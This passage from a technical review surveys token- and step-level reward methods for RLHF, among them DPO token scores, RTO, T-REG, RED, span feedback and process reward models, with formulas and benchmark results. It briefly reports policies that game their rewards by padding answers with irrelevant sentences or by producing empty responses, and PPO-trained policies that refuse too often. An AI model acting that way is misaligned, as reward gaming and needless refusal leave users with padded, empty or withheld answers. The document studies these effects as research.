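The policy then trains only on segments judged the same way as the whole response. The update skips bad segments in preferred responses, so it doesn't reinforce a factual slip in a good answer, and skips good segments in rejected responses, so it doesn't make a correctly quoted proverb less likely. The method works as a mask on an existing training algorithm. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested it with PPO, direct preference optimisation and rejection sampling, in which a model trains on its own best outputs.

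They justify the cuts with a formula for the total error of a segmentation into K segments:

error = Σₖ Σ_{t in segment k} (rₜ − r̄ₖ)² + c² · K

Here rₜ is the true reward of token t, r̄ₖ is the reward that all tokens in segment k share, and c² is the noise that each segment reward adds. In a simple example of the trade-off, six tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, c² is 1, and each segment's reward is the average of its tokens' true rewards.

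| Segmentation | Error from sharing a reward | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One segment of six tokens | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Six segments of one token | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Two segments, cut after the second token | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Two segments, cut after the third token | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The formula explains why both very coarse and very fine units can do badly, and why where the cuts fall matters as much as how many there are. It assumes that every token has a true reward and that a one-token segment has no more noise than a long one, although averaging over more tokens would normally reduce noise. It also leaves out errors in the estimated token scores that the method uses to find the cuts.

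Li, Xiong and colleagues report that adding the mask to the algorithms raised Qwen2-7B's win rates by about 10 points on 1,000 test prompts, which came from the same two datasets as the reward models' training data. The mask also raised the average score over 12 standard benchmarks by 0.8 points for direct preference optimisation, 1.2 for PPO and 1.9 for rejection sampling. For direct preference optimisation, more than nine tenths of the gain came from two benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the mask mainly prevented harm, since the unmasked algorithm scored 5.5 points below the original model and the masked version scored 0.8 points above it.

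Li, Xiong and colleagues trained their reward models on mathematical solutions with a label for every step, and on general responses for which annotators had rated every sentence on five qualities. Yin's and Qiu's reward models had no such information about the parts of a response. The results from Li, Xiong and colleagues therefore do not show that whole-response preferences are enough for adaptive cuts.

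## Dividing one preference or score among tokens

Labels for single tokens are rare because a response can contain thousands of tokens. Methods that reward every token therefore start from a preference between complete responses or a score for one complete response. They learn token rewards through the preference loss, calculate them from a policy trained on preferences, divide the response's score among its tokens, or compare a response with a lightly edited version.

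A label on a whole response constrains at most the total of its token scores, so each method of dividing that label among tokens needs an additional assumption. Two methods can give every response the same score and still rate different tokens as good.

### Learning token rewards inside the preference loss

The network that Yang and colleagues trained in 2023 gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, based on the token and its prefix. An aggregation function such as the sum or average combines these rewards into a score E for the response. The training data rank K responses to the same prompt, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that ranking:

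P(ranking) = Πₖ exp(Eₖ) / ( exp(Eₖ) + exp(Eₖ₊₁) + … + exp(E_K) )

where response 1 is the best and response K the worst. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the ranking has probability 0.49.

The policy can be trained on the rewards in two ways. If there are no sample answers, it generates text, and training makes the high-reward tokens more likely. When sample answers are available, the policy learns to imitate them, with each token weighted by its share of the total reward. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. These weights are never negative, so training still makes a wrong word in a sample answer more likely, but more slowly.

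The main extra computation comes from retraining the reward network as the policy's text changes. Yang and colleagues retrained it only during the first half of policy training, which saved 25–30% of the computation with little harm to results. The method shares a weakness with segment scores, because the network learns which tokens tend to appear in preferred responses, not which ones caused the preference. The approach also worked with PPO. In a later update, the group reports that token rewards raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 45.81%, compared with 40.77% for response-level rewards.

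### The token reward inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the known solution of the RLHF objective with its drift penalty,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares two responses. DPO can therefore put the log-ratio in place of the reward and train the policy directly. A response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the log-ratio splits into one term per token:

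score of token t = β · log( π(yₜ | prefix) / π₀(yₜ | prefix) )

With β at 0.1, a token whose probability DPO doubled scores 0.069, and one whose probability it halved scores −0.069.

So far the split is only bookkeeping. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what each term means by treating every token as an action with its own reward r(s, a), where s is the prefix and a the token. Under the drift penalty, the best policy satisfies

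β · log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log π₀(a | s) + V*(s + a)

where V* is the value of a prefix under the best policy, with drift costs included. Substituting the second line into the first gives

β · log( π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s + a) − V*(s)

The DPO score of a token is its immediate reward plus the change it makes to V*, the value of the prefix. When the only reward comes at the end, scoring prefixes with V* would make guided decoding match RLHF. V* requires too much computation to calculate exactly, but DPO estimates changes in it from preference pairs alone.

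In the earlier example, "Is 2100 a leap year?", suppose β is 1 and the frozen model opens with "No" or "Yes" equally often. After "No", it gives a sound reason (final reward 2) or a faulty one (final reward 0), again equally often. After "Yes", the reward is always 0. The prefix values are then 0.95 for the prompt, 1.43 after "No" and 0 after "Yes". If each reason counts as one token, the scores are as follows.

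| Response | Score of the opening | Score of the reason | Total | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No", sound reason | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 2 |
| "No", faulty reason | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 | 0 |
| "Yes", any reason | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |

Each total is the final reward minus 0.95, the value of the prompt, so the totals rank the responses correctly. "No" gets a positive score, even though the reward comes later, because it makes a good ending possible.

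### Why many token rewards fit the same preferences

Take any function Φ that assigns a number to every prefix, and change the token rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s + a) − Φ(s)

Over a complete response, all the added terms cancel except Φ at the end and Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the totals of all responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, so preferences between them stay the same. Suppose three tokens have rewards of 0.4 each. Setting Φ to 3 after the first token, −2 after the second and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 3.4, −4.6 and 2.4. The total is still 1.2, but the second token now appears far worse than the others. Rafailov and colleagues treat all such rewards as equivalent, because a 1999 theorem shows that they have the same optimal policy.

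DPO picks one member of each such family. Its scores come from probabilities, and the new probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. At every prefix, the average of e^(score/β) over next tokens, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities, must therefore equal 1. In the leap-year example, the openings give (e^0.48 + e^−0.95)/2, which is 1 apart from rounding. Only Φ = V* meets this condition everywhere, so perfect preference data would determine every DPO score. The data would not recover an original reward for each token, because the score mixes that reward with the value of what may follow.

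*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) derives a similar formula by assuming that a response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. This assumption is easy to satisfy for text because the whole reward can be put on the last token. The assumption therefore cannot identify the right division, and the formula is an optimal estimate only within the family of equivalent rewards.

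### Training on DPO scores

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), from Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trains a DPO policy and then uses its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO:

reward for token t = β₁ · log(π_dpo / π₀) − β₂ · log(π / π₀)

All three probabilities are for token t given its prefix, and π is the policy being trained. The last token also receives an ordinary response-level score, which Zhong and colleagues added to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

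If β₁ equals β₂ and there is no response-level score, the reward reduces to β · log(π_dpo / π). Its average is highest when π equals π_dpo, so PPO would only reproduce the DPO policy. Any gain over DPO has to come from unequal weights, the response-level score, or the path PPO takes before it reaches the optimum.

Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, RTO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 27.00%, compared with 17.40% for DPO and 19.47% for PPO. It matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. The comparison with PPO changes several things at once, because RTO combines a DPO model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, while PPO used a single 8-billion-parameter reward model. RTO also requires a DPO training run and a second large model to query during PPO, which Zhong and colleagues partly offset with a smaller value network.

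"DPO Meets PPO: Reinforced Token Optimization for RLHF" gives a theoretical argument for token rewards. A learner searches for the best response of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, with a strong language model's log probabilities as rewards. If the strong model gives some response a probability of at least A^(−ξ), and ξ + 1 is below H, token rewards reduce the number of trials from A^H to A^(ξ+1). With A = 2, H = 20 and ξ = 5, the learner needs 64 trials instead of about a million. But this learner observes the true token rewards, while the paper's method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), has to estimate them from preferences between complete responses.

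Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, trust derived token scores less and use them only to nudge DPO. They ask the frozen model to rewrite a response, once to make it better and once to make it worse. The prompt includes the full original response, and the model's probabilities for the original tokens under the two instructions give the score

r̂ₜ = p_better / (p_better + p_worse) − 0.5

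A token with probability 0.6 under the "better" instruction and 0.2 under the "worse" one scores 0.25. The DPO loss then gains a term that raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones:

added loss = −α · w · Σₜ β · r̂ₜ · log π(yₜ | prefix)

where the sum covers both responses, α sets the strength, and w is the probability the policy currently assigns to the wrong preference. The term therefore fades as the policy learns to rank a pair. Scoring a response takes only two runs of the model and no new labels.

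T-REG adds its regularization term to DPO and to SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen reference model, and compares the methods on the same preference data. Its table also includes RTO and the selective method, which trains only on the tokens with the most extreme DPO scores.

| Training method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval length-controlled (%) | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval length-controlled (%) | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard (%) |
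|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.0 | 35.9 | 68.9 | 58.6 |
| DPO with T-REG | 50.8 | 40.3 | 70.3 | 60.2 |
| SimPO | 52.5 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| SimPO with T-REG | 53.8 | 34.4 | 74.5 | 64.2 |
| RTO | 49.2 | 37.6 | 67.6 | 63.1 |
| Selective training on DPO scores | 48.5 | 33.1 | Text degenerated | Text degenerated |

T-REG beat its own baselines in all eight comparisons, but mostly by 1 to 2 points. When the added term used DPO-derived scores instead of the rewriting scores, Llama 3 reached 49.8% on AlpacaEval and 36.9% on Arena-Hard. Removing the weight w did more harm, lowering the Arena-Hard score to 35.1%, slightly below plain DPO. The benefit so depends on keeping the token scores secondary to the response-level preference.

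### Redistributing a finished score

A developer who already has a response-level reward model can divide its score without training anything else. Attention-based credit (ABC), a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues, uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token's internal state contributes to the final one:

reward for token t = aₜ · R(x, y), where the weights aₜ add up to 1

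The weights require no extra computation, but they are never negative, so every token in a response with a positive score gets a positive reward, including the wrong ones. A large weight also means only that the network drew heavily on a token, possibly because the token was bad.

RED, the method in *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, uses changes in the reward model's score instead:

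reward for token t = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The reward model already computes an internal state at every token, so applying its scalar head at each position adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, the response to a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse scores 0.8, and the opening "Yes" receives 0.4 of that. Other tokens can receive negative rewards.

If each token's reward is the change in score from adding that token, the rewards add up to R(x, y) minus the score of the prompt alone, so they leave the best policy unchanged. This holds even if the scores of partial responses are meaningless, as they can be after ordinary Bradley-Terry training. If PPO credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that point on, token t receives R(x, y) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The prefix score then acts as a baseline, which reduces noise if it predicts the final score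 but can add noise otherwise.

RED's advantage over PPO varied with the starting model. On a question-answering dataset, GPT-4 compared each trained policy with its starting model. With the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, RED won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%, while PPO won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With Llama 3, RED won 44.5% and lost 31.5%, while PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%, so their margins were almost equal. RED also moved the policy further from the starting model than PPO did, which makes comparisons after the same number of steps harder to interpret. ABC did worse than PPO on this dataset with both models.

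In a human study, 20 participants each answered ten questions and could select more than one response. On the question-answering data, they selected RED's responses 42.0% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. But in a safety task with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, adding RED to a simpler algorithm without a value function lowered the share of safe responses from 44.2% to 37.0%.

### Dividing GRPO's advantage with reward-model gradients

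A recent method changes nothing in GRPO except how a response's advantage is divided among its tokens. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, start from the gradient of the frozen reward model, which shows how its score would respond to small changes in the input. From this they estimate C(b), the gain from having candidate token b at a position instead of the policy's average choice. The credit for the token a that the policy actually chose is

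d = [ p(a) · C(a) − Σ_b p(b)² · C(b) ] / σ

where p is the policy's probability and σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. A positive d means that making the chosen token more likely should raise the reward.

Suppose "aluminium" and "iron" are the only candidates, "aluminium" is better by 2, and σ is 1. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, choosing "aluminium" has a credit of 0.5. At a probability of 0.9, the credit falls to 0.036, because little remains to be gained. The method then multiplies the response's advantage A by a weight for each token:

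advantage of token t = A · T · softmaxₜ(A · d / τ)

The softmax turns the T credits into positive shares that add up to 1, and τ controls how unequal they are. For three tokens with d/τ of 1, 0 and −1 and a response advantage of 1, the token advantages are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27. If the response advantage is −1, they are −0.27, −0.73 and −2.00, so the worst token is pushed down most. The weights average 1 and can't change the advantage's sign, so a bad token in a good response still becomes more likely.

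Hu and colleagues compared several rules for dividing credit, using the same lightly fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for each. P2T, another gradient method, estimates the effect of replacing tokens.

| How tokens get credit | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal advantages (GRPO) | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 |
| Changes in prefix score (RED) | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 |
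| Estimated effect of replacing tokens (P2T) | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 |
| Direction-aware weights | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 |
| The same weights, shuffled within each response | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 |

The shuffled control, which assigned the same weights to random tokens, did worse than equal credit, so the gain depends on which tokens get the large weights. RED's collapse shows that a division that leaves the best policy unchanged can still ruin training. One possible reason is that GRPO has no value function to compensate for errors in the prefix scores.

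The direction-aware result is an average over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points on AlpacaEval. Only this method has repeated runs. Its advantage on AlpacaEval varied with the starting model. It was 12.2 points for the Qwen3 base model, 5.5 for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, 2.9 for the Llama base model and 0.9, which is within the noise, for an instruction-tuned Qwen3. The method increased GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%. It requires a reward model with the same vocabulary as the policy, and it approximates swapping one word for another as a small change to the input.

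Dividing credit can matter more when a response has several rewards. For example, a reward for correctly formatted tool calls depends on only a few tags, so if every token gets equal credit, most of the credit goes to unrelated text. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each reward and applies it mainly to the tokens relevant to that reward. A baseline computes the same advantages but gives every token their sum. The targeted version had the best average on three tasks with six models, and its lead grew with the number of rewards.

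### Labelling the tokens that an edit changes

Another approach makes the two responses in a preference pair nearly identical, so that few tokens can explain the preference. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude-2 improve the less preferred response in each pair of an existing dataset with minimal edits. They then used the edited version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

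Their reward model averages token rewards inside a Bradley-Terry loss. If both versions have T tokens and the unchanged tokens keep the same rewards, those tokens cancel, leaving

loss = −log σ( (1/T) · [ Σ r(new tokens) − Σ r(replaced tokens) ] )

The loss then raises the rewards of the new tokens and lowers those of the tokens they replaced. Because of the averaging, small edits in long responses push token rewards towards extreme values. If an edit changes one token in a 50-token response, and the new token has a reward of 1 and the old one −1, the averages differ by only 0.04 and the preference probability is 0.51. A probability of 0.9 would require the two rewards to differ by about 110.

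The cancellation is also only approximate. Edits change a response's length, and an unchanged word after an edit has a different prefix, so a left-to-right model may score it differently. Edits can also change tokens that were not mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a response wrongly lists iron instead of aluminium among the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit corrects the list but also replaces a later, mostly true sentence on the uses of iron, so the loss penalises that sentence along with the error.

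Xu and colleagues separated the effect of the edits from that of token rewards. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with token rewards beat a reference model in 51.6% of comparisons. A model trained on the same edited data with one reward per response won 51.2%, and one trained with ordinary PPO won 46.5%. The 0.4-point difference between the first two is smaller than the 1.8-point uncertainty in each figure, so nearly all of the gain over ordinary PPO came from the edited pairs. Part of that gain may reflect the judge, because a Claude model both made the edits and compared the responses. Token rewards seemed to speed up training, since PPO reached its best performance in two hours instead of four.

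### A reward model that rewrites the response

*Sequence-to-sequence reward modelling* sounds like another name for response-level scoring, but it produces token scores. The name describes the reward model's input and output, which are both text. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, train a language model on ordinary preference pairs. Given the rejected response, it learns to write the preferred one, and given the preferred response, it learns to copy it:

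loss = −log P(preferred | prompt, rejected) − log P(preferred | prompt, preferred)

During reinforcement learning, the reward model rewrites each response from the policy. Every token before the first difference between the response and the rewrite earns +1. From that point in the response, the reward model predicts each token from the ones before it. A token that differs from the prediction earns −1, and a token that matches earns 0. If the rewrite keeps a response's first five tokens and four of the rest differ from the predictions, the total score is 5 − 4 = 1.

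Scoring tokens by exact match can penalise the policy for a harmless synonym, for example when the rewriting model replaces "big" with "large". The method is also sensitive to the balance between rewards and penalties. When Zhou, Ji and colleagues kept only the negative scores, the 2-billion-parameter policy produced empty responses 68.5% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter policy 86% of the time, since an empty response has no tokens to penalise.

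They also compared two versions of PPO, one using the individual token scores and the other using their sum as a single reward for each response. The table shows how often each version beat ordinary PPO, as judged by GPT-4.

| Task and size of policy | Summed score (%) | Token scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe dialogue, 2 billion parameters | 74.1 | 87.7 |
| Safe dialogue, 7 billion | 71.6 | 75.6 |
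| Dialogue summaries, 2 billion | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Dialogue summaries, 7 billion | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| Reddit summaries, 2 billion | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| Reddit summaries, 7 billion | 72.9 | 72.1 |

Even the summed version clearly beat ordinary PPO, so most of the improvement comes from learning to rewrite. Token scores added a lot in safe dialogue and almost nothing in summarisation. The paper reports spreads of about 11 to 24 points for these figures, but nearly all of the spreads equal p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. That is the variance of a single win-or-loss comparison, not the uncertainty in the win rate.

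On the safety task, token scores also preserved more of the policy's helpfulness, which win rates don't show. Ordinary PPO taught the policies to refuse too often, and the 7-billion-parameter policy's helpfulness score, assigned by a separate model, fell from −2.65 before training to −12.23. It fell to −8.22 with summed scores and only to −4.03 with token scores. A plausible explanation is that token scores penalise the particular words that make an answer unsafe, so training pushes the policy less towards refusing altogether.

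### Sentences first, then tokens

S2T-RLHF, the two-step method of Chen and colleagues, uses one rule to divide reward among sentences and another to divide it among tokens. Sentences often depend on each other, as the steps of an argument do, so the sentence rule tries to avoid giving any of them too little reward. Tokens within a sentence differ much more in importance, so the token rule can concentrate the reward on a few of them. A name, a number or "not" can change the meaning, while most function words cannot.

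In the sentence stage, the bargaining formula gives each sentence i a utility uᵢ that reflects its influence on the response's score and how well that influence agrees with the other sentences'. It maximises

log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log u_K

A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so leaving one sentence with almost nothing costs more than a large share for another sentence can make up. Sentence i then receives R · uᵢ / Σ u. In the token stage, a small network gives each token a positive number α, and the token receives its proportion of the sentence's reward:

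reward for token t = sentence reward · αₜ / Σ α

If a sentence has a reward of 0.6 and its three tokens have α values of 4, 1 and 1, the tokens receive rewards of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The network trains together with the policy and has no token labels, so it gets no direct signal about which word mattered. The sentence stage takes the most compute because, with eight sentences and four alternative wordings of each, the reward model has to score 32 extra responses for every one the policy writes.

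With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat ordinary response-level PPO in 53.0% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%. Against ABC it won 51.5% and lost 38.0%, and against *SCAR*, which divides scores by a rule from game theory, it won 48.1% and lost 43.1%. It beat a version with only the token stage by 48.6% to 41.6%. These margins support using both stages, but they come from a single 9-billion-parameter policy. The full method ended further from the starting model than any of its simpler versions, so smaller changes to the policy do not explain its stability.

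### Whether a single token can deserve a score

Chen and colleagues object to pure token-level rewards because, they argue, tokens often have no meaning outside the text around them. People judge claims, tone and whether an answer follows instructions, none of which belongs to a single token. The token "The" could begin a correct answer or a wrong one, so it is hard to say what a score for it would measure.

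Under the equation that Rafailov and colleagues derive, a token's score can measure how much the token changes the expected outcome, so it doesn't have to measure the token's own quality. Even a fragment of a word can change the expected outcome. "The" would usually score near zero because it leaves most continuations open, while "No" in the leap-year example scores 0.48. In the sentence "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", the running total would drop at "fruit" and recover at "incorrect", so the final total would still be right.

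This reply works for scores that depend only on the text so far, such as those from DPO and RED. These scores are forecasts, so they depend on which policy writes the rest of the response. A risky opening may lead to a good response under one policy and a bad one under another, so a forecast made for one policy can be wrong for another. Attention weights, gradients, edits and rewriting scores use the complete response, so the score they give "fruit" can reflect the later correction. But they apply only to that finished response and do not estimate what else might have followed the token.

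The reply also sets a standard that existing scores may not meet. A developer could check them against advantages estimated from many sampled completions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues knew of no benchmark for token scores in 2024 and relied on a few examples. In one, the prompt called for capitalizing only the first letter of "Test", but the response was entirely in capitals. Plain DPO gave this response a positive score, while T-REG gave it a negative one.

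## Labels collected for spans and reasoning steps

A person or program can label individual parts of a response directly, which avoids the assumptions needed to divide a response-level label among them. However, annotators may disagree about where a fault begins and ends, and a label on a reasoning step can mean either that the step is correct or that it is likely to lead to a correct answer.

### A reward model for each kind of error

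In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected span labels for answers that a small language model had written to factual questions, using supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, claims that were false or unsupported by the passages, and answers that left out information.

Two annotators labelled the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim and whether a sub-sentence (a piece cut at commas and semicolons) was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore used one reward model to score relevance by sub-sentence, a second to score factuality by sentence, and a third to score completeness for the full response.

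The first two models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. Missing information has no location in the text, so the completeness model learns from pairs of full responses through the Bradley-Terry loss. In PPO, each score goes to the last token of the segment it covers:

reward at token t = Σ wₖ · Rₖ(segment of model k that ends at t) − drift penalty

The weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The paper's example question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer wrongly says that it takes longer, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second gets 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1, where the last 0.3 is for the completeness of the whole answer.

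The weights also affect answer length. A true but irrelevant sentence without commas gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if the factuality model marks it as correct, so the policy can sometimes increase its reward by padding answers. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer became about a third shorter. When they removed the relevance model, answers were about three quarters longer than with all three models, because the policy copied large parts of the passages.

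For comparison, the same annotators gave ordinary preferences between four answers to each question, which were used to train a response-level reward model. On 200 test questions, people found fewer irrelevant passages and fewer factual errors in answers from the model trained on fine-grained feedback. They judged those answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest ties. The result for overall quality was weaker, with 61 wins (30.5%) to 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

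The narrower questions were also easier for a reward model to learn. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference. But the fine-grained version has both smaller units and separate criteria, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the location of the errors.

### From marked spans to rewritten responses

Span labels can also be used to train a policy without a reward model. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read pairs of answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave to demanding questions about a document. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and picked the better answer. On average, they marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked spans per response. The 1,448 marked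 spans were long, at roughly 80 words each and about 115,000 words in total.

The same Llama model then rewrote each response, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. A response with three disliked spans produces a chain of four versions. CH-Wang and colleagues treated each version as better than the one before it. The chain can therefore be split into three pairs of neighbouring versions, or reduced to one pair of the original and the final rewrite. They trained the policy on such pairs with DPO or a related loss, using validation data to choose the loss for each kind of pair.

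They compared the trained policies by Elo score, a rating from chess that is calculated from wins and losses.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites as examples to imitate | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary A/B preferences | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
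| Neighbouring versions, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over A/B preferences corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. People judged only 263 pairs across all seven policies, so the lead's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. In the automated judge's 2,898 comparisons, the lead is 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

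The two arms started preference training from different models. The rewrite versions first had an extra round of imitation training on the final rewrites, which the A/B version skipped because it has no rewrites. The second row shows that this round had no effect by itself, but it could have prepared the model for preference training.

In the last three rows, pairs that differ in one span did only slightly better than pairs of the original and the final rewrite, and the difference is not statistically significant. Most of the benefit of the marks therefore seems to come from pairing a response with a much better one, rather than from isolating each fault. Xu and colleagues' experiment with minimal edits suggested the same. Very similar pairs are also risky, because training on neighbouring versions with plain DPO could collapse.

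### Human labels for reasoning steps

A mathematical solution divides into steps more naturally than an essay does, and each step is usually right or wrong. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models on grade-school math problems. Liu and colleagues report that the rate of wrong answers was almost the same whether solutions were selected with the outcome model (14.8%) or the process model (14.1%), but the process model lowered the rate of reasoning errors from 4.4% to 3.5%.

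A year later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made step labels prominent. It used harder problems, from the MATH benchmark, and far more labels. Lightman and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to write one step per line. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were wrong ones that the current process model had rated highly, because labelling mistakes the model already detects adds little. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

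The process model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. This slightly favours short solutions. If every step gets 0.95, a 5-step solution scores 0.77 and a 20-step solution scores 0.36. Using the minimum instead of the product changed accuracy by less than a point.

Lightman and colleagues tested the models by best-of-N selection, in which each model chose among 1,860 finished solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The process model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome model did so for 72.4%, according to Liu and colleagues. On recent examination questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores in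 this experiment.

The main comparison also isn't like for like. The outcome model learned from a dataset about ten times as large, made of different solutions with a different balance of right and wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large process model replaced the human labellers. Small reward models learned from identical solutions with one of three kinds of label:

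- step labels from the large model, up to the first error
- one label per solution from the large model, which is "correct" only if it finds no faulty step
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best selection at every dataset size, and the final-answer check gave the worst.

Lightman and colleagues consider the large model's solution labels a more relevant baseline than the final-answer check, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The check passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and Lightman's team suspects that MATH exaggerates this weakness.

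The advantage of step labels over the large model's solution labels measures the value of knowing where the first error is. Their advantage over the final-answer check also includes the harm from mislabelled solutions, and is the relevant gap for a developer whose alternative is a free automatic check. Producing the large model's solution labels by hand would take a lot of work, because confirming that a solution has no faulty step takes the same reading as finding the first one.

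### Step labels from repeated attempts

The sampling that estimates Q-values can also label steps without human annotators. A language model completes the solution N times from a given step. If K of these completions, called rollouts, reach the known answer, the step's soft label is K/N. Its hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the answer and 0 if none do.

If the true success rate is q, the standard error of the soft label is

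√( q(1 − q) / N )

With q = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. In 29% of cases, the label will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, so 32 would bring it down to 0.09. Even eight per step requires a lot of computation for a large dataset. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, labelled about a million steps with eight continuations each, or about eight million in total.

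Some methods reward a step for how much it changes the success rate. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one by Setlur and colleagues, which adds the success rate under the current policy to the improvement since the previous step under a separate reference policy. A difference between two estimates is noisier than either estimate. If a step raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, and each rate is estimated from eight continuations, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.25, more than twice the gain itself.

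A hard label marks a step correct if at least one sampled completion from it succeeds. With eight completions, a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting the same label as a step from which it always succeeds. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the success counts as binomial and finds that "correct" labels based on few successes are the least reliable.

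More continuations reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. In the leap-year answer, the second step gives 2100 divided by 400 as exactly 5. Suppose six of eight continuations correct this error and conclude that 2100 is not a leap year. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, yet a person would mark the step as wrong. A correct step can also get a low label if it leads into a part of the problem that the model usually gets wrong.

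Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels from seven language models with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and using stronger models or more continuations did not fix the mismatch. Xie and colleagues regard the mismatch as label noise, because the correctness of a step should not depend on which model finishes the solution. That view is right for a model meant to find errors. But for a search that chooses which unfinished solution to continue, the relevant quantity is the chance of success, which rollout labels measure.

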